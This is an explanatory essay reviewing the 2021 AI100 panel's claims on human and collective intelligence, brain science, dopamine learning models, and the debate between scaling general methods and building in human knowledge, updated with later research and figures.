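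Two larger analyses followed in 2021, before the panel reported. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, again found c, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found that c predicted performance on a separate task with a correlation of 0.26, half the checkers figure. Only 366 of those groups were in samples that took members' IQs into account. The successful replications listed in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* all come from Woolley and her collaborators, so independent confirmation would be more useful than another large pool of the same team's data.

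The measure of social sensitivity also has problems. Participants look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that describes the person's state of mind. Many healthy adults score near the top, so it is hard to tell them apart, and Bates and Gupta found that people with higher IQs do better. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* found that the test predicted c equally well in groups that met online and in person. The test therefore probably measures something broader than skill at reading faces, though some of that may be general intelligence.

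The panel's claims about the wisdom of crowds, where people make separate estimates and someone averages them, were better supported. It stressed that the estimates must be independent. Suppose 100 people guess a quantity and each is typically off by 10. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone read the same news story, the average will typically be off by about 5.5, and adding more people will hardly help.

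### Knowledge in other people's heads

AI100 also argues that individuals understand less than they think, because they draw on what their community knows. It cites an experiment that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism.

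People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It differed from ordinary overconfidence in that ratings fell much less when the researchers asked about facts such as capital cities, and hardly at all for film plots or procedures such as baking cookies. People can usually tell whether they know a capital, but with a zipper they seem to mistake recognizing the parts, or being able to work it out with the zipper in hand, for already knowing the explanation.

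None of this shows that other people's knowledge causes the illusion. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested that in 2016 by describing invented natural phenomena, such as glowing rocks. Participants thought they understood a phenomenon better when they read that scientists had explained it, even though they hadn't read the explanation. This didn't happen when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret, so the effect depended on people having access to it.

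The evidence for practical uses of this research is weaker. In 2013 Philip Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues reported that asking people to explain how a policy works made their political views more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about a thousand people. Participants again reported understanding less, but their views did not become more moderate.

### Three accounts of intelligence in the brain

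The panel describes three "partially competing" ideas from neuroscience. One is that intelligent people process complex information more efficiently. The panel cites Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues, who recorded the brain waves of 122 people doing simple reaction tasks. The speed of the later waves, which reflect attention and memory more than raw perception, explained about 80% of the differences in general intelligence. The researchers found no sign that the brains of more intelligent people ran faster overall. In a later experiment, nicotine made people's reactions quicker but did not raise their intelligence scores, so speed may be a by-product of a well-organized brain rather than the cause of intelligence.

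Another account links higher intelligence to more efficient connections between brain regions. Researchers treat the regions as points in a network and count the steps, d, on the shortest route between each pair. The network's efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs, so a direct link counts as 1 and a route of four steps as 0.25. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found shorter routes in people with higher IQs, but they had scanned only 19 people. In 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues looked for the relationship in 1,096 people and did not find it, though other measures of connectivity may predict IQ better. In 2021 the panel still described this account as gaining support.

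Both accounts fit the common view that intelligence depends mostly on regions at the front and upper back of the brain. Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory, which the panel calls more radical, attributes intelligence to the whole brain and identifies it with flexibility. On this theory, strong, well-used connections let people apply what they already know, while weaker connections let the brain reach the unusual states it needs for new problems. The brain can do both because it is a "small-world" network, with dense local clusters and a few long-range links. Even a few long-range links greatly shorten the routes across a network. In a ring of 1,000 points, each joined to its 10 nearest neighbors, the average route between two points is about 50 steps. Redirecting one link in a hundred to a random point cuts that by well over half and leaves the local clusters almost intact.

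Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and colleagues published a direct test of the theory in 2026, using brain scans and test scores from 831 young adults. General intelligence was related to connections across many networks, including weak long-distance ones, and to a small-world layout, as the theory predicts. This is the best evidence so far for the distributed view, but it is correlational and comes from the theory's own author. Nobody has yet shown that making a brain's network more flexible makes a person more intelligent.

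### Dopamine and the arithmetic of surprise

The panel called reinforcement learning a "goldmine of ideas" for understanding how the brain learns, because researchers can link each part of the theory to processes in cells. The central idea is the reward prediction error, δ, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the reward the animal expects from a situation onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. After each step the animal corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error:

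new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The animal cannot predict the light, so it expects nothing beforehand, and its surprise at the light equals the value the light has acquired.

| Trial | Surprise at the light | Surprise at the juice | Value of the light afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
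| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The surprise moves from the juice to the light. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells first fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that preceded the juice, and they stopped firing when expected juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the cells' activity matched the formula. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence by activating rats' dopamine cells when a fully expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a signal they would otherwise have ignored.

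AI100 claimed consensus only on dopamine's "central role" in learning, motivation, habit and several other functions, and that claim still holds. Researchers have challenged the formula more. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals work backward from a reward to find its likely cause. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. Mice that gradually learn to expect the sugar should be less surprised by it, but their dopamine response grew. The same laboratory later found that mice rewarded every ten minutes needed about a tenth as many trials to learn as mice rewarded every minute. The basic formula, with its fixed α, has no term for the time between trials.

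Supporters of the prediction-error theory have answers to some of this. In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues gave mice extra rewards without the signal, and found that the prediction-error formula explained the dopamine responses if the model realistically represented what the mice could infer about each moment. The backward-looking theory did not explain them. The same year, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in a region at the back of the striatum tracked how unusual an action was for the animal, whatever its reward, which could help to build habits. Reward prediction error still explains a great deal, but it now looks like one of several things dopamine signals.

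### Prediction against explanation

Computer models of the mind have gone back and forth between logic and neural networks, and in 2021 neural networks were ahead. The panel asked whether it is better to make accurate predictions of behavior without knowing why they are right, or less accurate predictions "but with a clear logic behind them". Bayesian models, for example, have a clear logic. The researcher specifies what a person believes beforehand and uses probability theory to work out how new evidence should change those beliefs. When a prediction goes wrong, the researcher can see which assumption failed.

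The question became much more concrete in July 2025, when Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training used the same penalty as for ordinary text, but counted only the words that stood for a participant's choice. On participants it had not seen, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialized models. Centaur could also predict choices in altered versions of the experiments and in some new ones.

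Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that predicting behavior in this way does not provide a theory of the mind. When they gave Centaur a memory test, it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to tell the model always to give one particular response, it often still predicted the original participants' choices. That suggests Centaur, though meant to explain people, had learned regularities in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task. Jia and Liang found the same weakness in the question-answering models of 2017.

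Binz and colleagues still made good use of Centaur in an experiment where people chose between two products based on expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple, readable model missed, then used those cases to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Researchers can use a model that nobody understands to find how much is left to explain and where to look, but they still have to get the explanation elsewhere. The two sides of the panel's debate therefore need each other more than its wording implies.

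### What the panel left unsolved

The panel called the nature of consciousness an open question and doubted that anyone needs to answer it to understand intelligence. It cited a paper on integrated information theory by Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and colleagues as an example of claimed progress. In this theory, consciousness is the degree to which a system's parts form a single whole, and it is located mainly toward the back of the brain. According to the main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part.

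Supporters of both theories agreed on a joint test, which the Cogitate Consortium published in 2025. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for up to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but they did not. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but the researchers found almost no sign of it. Each theory got some other predictions right, so the results counted against both theories but ruled out neither. When the first results appeared in 2023, Koch conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier that science would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness.

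The panel also found it "largely mysterious" how people combine information from their senses, bodies, tools and other people. This understates what is known about the senses. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the researchers blurred the image, people relied more on touch, by almost exactly the statistically optimal amount. No comparable formula describes how people combine a memory, a colleague's advice and a Wikipedia article.

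The other large gap was shared intention, the ability to pursue a goal together and know that it is shared. Felix Warneken and colleagues showed in 2006 that this ability appears early. An adult played simple cooperative games with toddlers and with young chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped. The toddlers tried to get the adult to play again, but the chimpanzees never did. The panel saw little progress toward rigorous models of this ability, and noted that AI researchers had worked far more on competition than on cooperation. As an example of a newer approach, it cited a Facebook program for Hanabi, a card game in which players win or lose together and can give each other only limited hints. It was still unknown whether strategies that programs learn from each other would work with human partners.

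The 2021 panel expected later AI100 reports to continue the debate about prediction and explanation. But none of the 12 main takeaways Smith lists from the 2026 panel's report is about human intelligence.

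## Did the panel think that building in human-like reasoning works?

Psychologists still disagree about how people think, so engineers have to decide how much of human thinking to try to copy. *Does it appear “building in how we think” works as an engineering strategy*, the last of AI100's 12 standing questions, compares this choice to nature and nurture. Designers can write expert knowledge into a specialized system, or use a general method and let the system learn from data. The quoted phrase goes back to a March 2019 essay, which drew a reply within a week.

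### Sutton and Brooks

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and pleases them, but then progress stalls, and somebody overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation. Researchers plan as if computing power will stay the same, but its price falls so fast that it soon matters more than their expertise. Sutton wrote that search, which examines many possibilities, and learning both seem to keep improving as computation grows.

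In his essay, Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think". AI100's question omits the second "we think", and so loses part of his point, that researchers may be wrong about how their own minds work. The finding that people overestimated how well they understood zippers gives this some support. Sutton added that space, objects and symmetry are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering such things.

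Chess, Sutton's first example, fits his argument less neatly than his essay suggests. IBM's Deep Blue won by searching up to 200 million positions a second, but its designers had chosen the some 8,000 features it used to score each position, and grandmasters had prepared its openings. The 2021 panel went further than Sutton and wrote that championship-level chess programs contain no chess-specific strategies. That was premature, because Stockfish, the leading program at the time, still used hand-written rules for some lopsided positions. Its developers removed them in 2023 because a neural network had made them unnecessary, which fits the trend Sutton described.

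Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for building intelligent behavior out of simple reactions to the world, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that general methods move human work elsewhere instead of removing it. People still choose the network's design and training procedure and label the examples. He called this "sleight of hand". He also thought some knowledge was worth building in. For example, a vision network had read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red, but the network could not work out an object's real color from its pixels, which change with the light.

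Much of Brooks's reply is about the resources AI requires. He pointed out that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. He concluded that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. Michael Littman, who later chaired the 2021 panel, discussed both essays in AIhub's *Computing up* (2019), a podcast episode from that April. Several of the limits in the panel's answer also appear in Brooks's reply.

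### A pendulum, or a delay?

AI100 describes the field's history as a pendulum. In the 1960s and 1970s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general problem solvers. Expert systems, which relied on hand-coded knowledge, overtook general problem solvers in the 1980s. Deep learning swung the field back in the 2010s, once it had enough data and fast enough processors.

MYCIN, an early expert system, shows why people found built-in knowledge attractive. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists found 65% of MYCIN's treatment plans acceptable, while five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. But as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes, such a program lacked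 any expertise that doctors couldn't put into words.

The pendulum image leaves out the important fact that learning from data is as old as the general problem solvers. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but learning needed better algorithms and decades of cheaper computation before it could outperform other methods. On that reading, which is close to Sutton's, the field's history looks more like a long delay than a swing, and there is less reason to expect a swing back. The panel did expect one, because it saw general methods running into six limits.

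### Computation, model size and energy

Moore's law, the doubling of processing power about every two years, had ended. The panel noted that the chip industry had dropped this goal from its roadmap in 2014. Companies were responding with specialized hardware such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. Brooks had feared that each new problem would need its own chip. That has mostly not happened, because most of the computation in language, image and protein models is multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can run all of them.

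The panel's second limit was model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the previous record holder, which was three months older. The panel cited OpenAI's calculation that computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. With a doubling time of d months, computation grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

This gives about 11 for d = 3.5 and 1.4 for Moore's law, where d = 24. The panel correctly called the faster rate "unsupportable". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

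| Rate | Growth in one year | Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 (61 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Estimated computation | 4.2-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 11-fold | 190,000-fold |

Growth therefore slowed a great deal but stayed much faster than Moore's law, because companies spent more. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The panel described the trend correctly but was wrong to treat its end as a barrier.

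It also treated computation and model size as one thing. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so a company can spend more computation on a larger model or on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They fitted the average penalty per token, L, to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

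L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

No amount of training removes the 1.69, since nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The 0.25, which is most of the avoidable error, came from training on too little text. With about the same computation, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.94, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Epoch's researchers later corrected the constants, but they agreed that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate.

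The same formula shows why scaling is expensive. Training a model with ten times more parameters on ten times more text takes a hundred times more computation, but only about halves the avoidable error. Companies kept paying to scale up because a small drop in the penalty can still bring a large gain in ability.

The panel was relaxed about energy use. It mentioned a 2015 warning that computing and communications could use half the world's electricity by 2030, but said companies were improving efficiency fast enough to keep their carbon footprints stable. It also said that offsetting the emissions from training GPT-3 would cost only a few thousand dollars. That is about right if offsets are cheap. Researchers at Google estimated the emissions at 552 tonnes, which would cost $5,520 to offset at $10 a tonne.

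The reassurance did not last, as Microsoft, the panel's example of a green company, reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen by more than a fifth since 2020. The warning was also wrong, because its figure was far too high. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use about 3% in 2030. But the pressure on supplies is local, and political opposition may restrict construction before physical limits do. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the 2026 panel says that AI investment is straining energy and freshwater supplies. American voters had just rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

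### Data, brittleness and meaning

The panel gave heart-lung transplants as an example of scarce data, counting only a few hundred worldwide. The true number is several thousand, but that is still small for deep learning, and data of this kind remains scarce. The limit on language data arrived more slowly. In 2024 Epoch estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and expected developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032.

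The panel's objection that AI systems are brittle has held up better than its others. The panel wrote that changing a single pixel could make a system see a bus as a banana. In the paper it cites, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues instead changed every pixel by a tiny amount, in whichever direction raised the network's error. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 0.007 is invisible, but if all the changes raise the error, their combined effect equals that of changing one number by about 1,050. In the paper's best-known picture, the network goes from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon". Other researchers have fooled networks by changing one pixel, mostly in very small images.

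More computation has not fixed this, even in Go, one of Sutton's best examples. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing itself and is much stronger than any human. The attacker won over 97% of its games by letting KataGo surround its stones with a large ring, which KataGo then failed to defend. A strong amateur learned the method and beat a similar program in 14 games out of 15.

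The last limit concerned meaning. Google Translate would translate "the keyboard is alive" as readily as "the keyboard is dead", and the panel thought a person would stop to consider why only one of the two metaphors works. The example is weak, because a human translator would also translate the odd sentence literally. Experiments on what networks store give better evidence. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small language model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and its internal activity represented the board it had never seen. In a later experiment, models gave driving directions for New York with nearly 100% accuracy, but the map implied by their answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%.

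Larger models pick up knowledge that nobody built into them. Stanford HAI reports that, in a study of more than 18,000 videos, Google's video generator Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. Statistical learning can evidently produce something like a model of the world, though one good result doesn't show how complete that model is.

### The verdict, and a crossword program

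The panel called both extreme positions straw men and placed the answer "somewhere in between". It wrote that researchers will likely need both general methods and special-purpose, hand-coded ones, along with faster processors and more data. It also wrote that the "recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end" and that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, "may be where the most progress" comes over the decade to about 2031.

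AI100's example of a hybrid was Dr. Fill, a program by Matt Ginsberg that beat all the human entrants at the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. AI100 acknowledges that the program made more mistakes than the human champions and won on speed. Dan Klein and Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley contributed to the winning version, in which a neural network scored possible answers to each clue and a search procedure looked for answers whose crossing letters agreed.

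To see why the combination helps, suppose the clue is "Male cat, maybe", and the network gives CAT a probability of 0.6 and TOM 0.4. The crossing word starts in the same square, and its clue makes T nine times as likely as C. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for CAT and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for TOM, so TOM is now 86% likely. The rule that crossing words share a letter is exact, so training a network to learn it from examples would be wasted effort.

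In 2022 the Berkeley group reported that its solver completed 82% of *New York Times* puzzles without an error, up from 57% for the previous best. The gain came largely from better neural networks, but the solver still handled crossings explicitly. Later researchers replaced the specialized network with a general-purpose language model, again using a search procedure around it, and got 93% on *Times* puzzles.

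### Does choosing a network count?

AI100 argued that even at "peak nurture" designers had to match the network to the task, using transformers for language and convolutional networks for vision. Brooks had made the same point. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat can appear on the left or on the right. A layer of 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, needs 1,728 weights. If every output of that layer had its own connection to every number in a 224-by-224 image, the layer would need about 483 billion weights, more than GPT-3 has.

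That is human knowledge, but about pictures rather than how people reason. Sutton is inconsistent about such knowledge. In his essay, he accepts convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" in modern networks, then lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in.

The panel's pairing was already out of date. In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The knowledge built into convolutional networks was a substitute for data, and lost much of its value once there was enough data. Transformers have since spread well beyond text, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists their leading results in other fields among the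 annual report's past predictions. Convolutional networks remain competitive given similar resources, so there is no longer one right architecture for vision.

AlphaFold followed a similar path. The second version had a component built around the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. For the third, in 2024, DeepMind dropped that component and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead. Its designers still made many choices, as Brooks would point out, but they built in less knowledge of the subject.

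### Scaling or hybrids?

The 2026 panel credited scaling with the main advances, directly answering its predecessors' doubts. Wooldridge discussed the earlier misjudgment in a November 2026 talk, which AI100 advertised as being about why the field's insiders "underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

But Smith also reports that the 2026 panel thinks scaling is running into data and compute constraints, which is close to what the 2021 panel feared. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Transformer, however, found little hard evidence in mid-2026 that scaling would soon stop working. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress that have all kept working: training on text, reinforcement learning, computation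 while answering, and the software that lets models act as agents.

The disagreement is partly about what "scaling" covers. Letting a model reason for longer is a form of search, one of Sutton's two general methods. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A proof checker can then identify a correct proof. Running out of training text may slow the scaling of training without limiting this kind of search.

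The proof checker is also the best argument for the panel's side, because it is a symbolic program that people wrote and it follows exact rules. The same is true of the programming languages in which models write and run code, and of the automatic tests used to reward them in training. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, shows unusually clearly how much its symbolic engine and its language model each contribute. On 30 past problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written hints about which lines to draw, and 25 with the language model suggesting the lines. In 2025, however, general language models reached gold-medal level at the olympiad without a symbolic engine.

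For its neurosymbolic forecast, the panel cited a 2020 paper in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for hybrid systems with large stores of explicit knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and internal models of the world. In July 2025 Marcus wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could run code. xAI had reported that tools raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam from about 25% to 39%, although those tools included web search. Marcus still holds that large language models are not enough. New Savanna's *The Paradox of Contemporary AI* (2026) lists him with Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever as critics of existing architectures.

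He is right that these systems are hybrids. But a Python interpreter is a general tool, and the model learns when to use it. Sutton warned against building in how experts think about a field such as medicine or chess, and nobody has done that here. The hybrids that succeeded were mostly large neural networks with symbolic tools attached, so the panel's call for combining methods has held up better than its suggestion that deep learning's dominance might end.

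Systems with more symbolic structure are still small. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program with no neural network on the harder ARC puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public set for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest with about 24%, it reached 31.53%, which is good evidence that the two approaches make different mistakes. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored far higher, but used vastly more computation. Investors have mostly funded other approaches. Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic start-up, raised $13.5 million in March 2026, while LeCun's company, which builds learned models of the world, raised over $1 billion, according to Transformer.

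Sutton is also dissatisfied with language models, but for nearly the opposite reason to Marcus. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson. Brooks said in 2019 that training data brings in human knowledge, and Sutton now agrees but draws the opposite conclusion. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build a system that learns from its own experience, but his company has not yet released a product.
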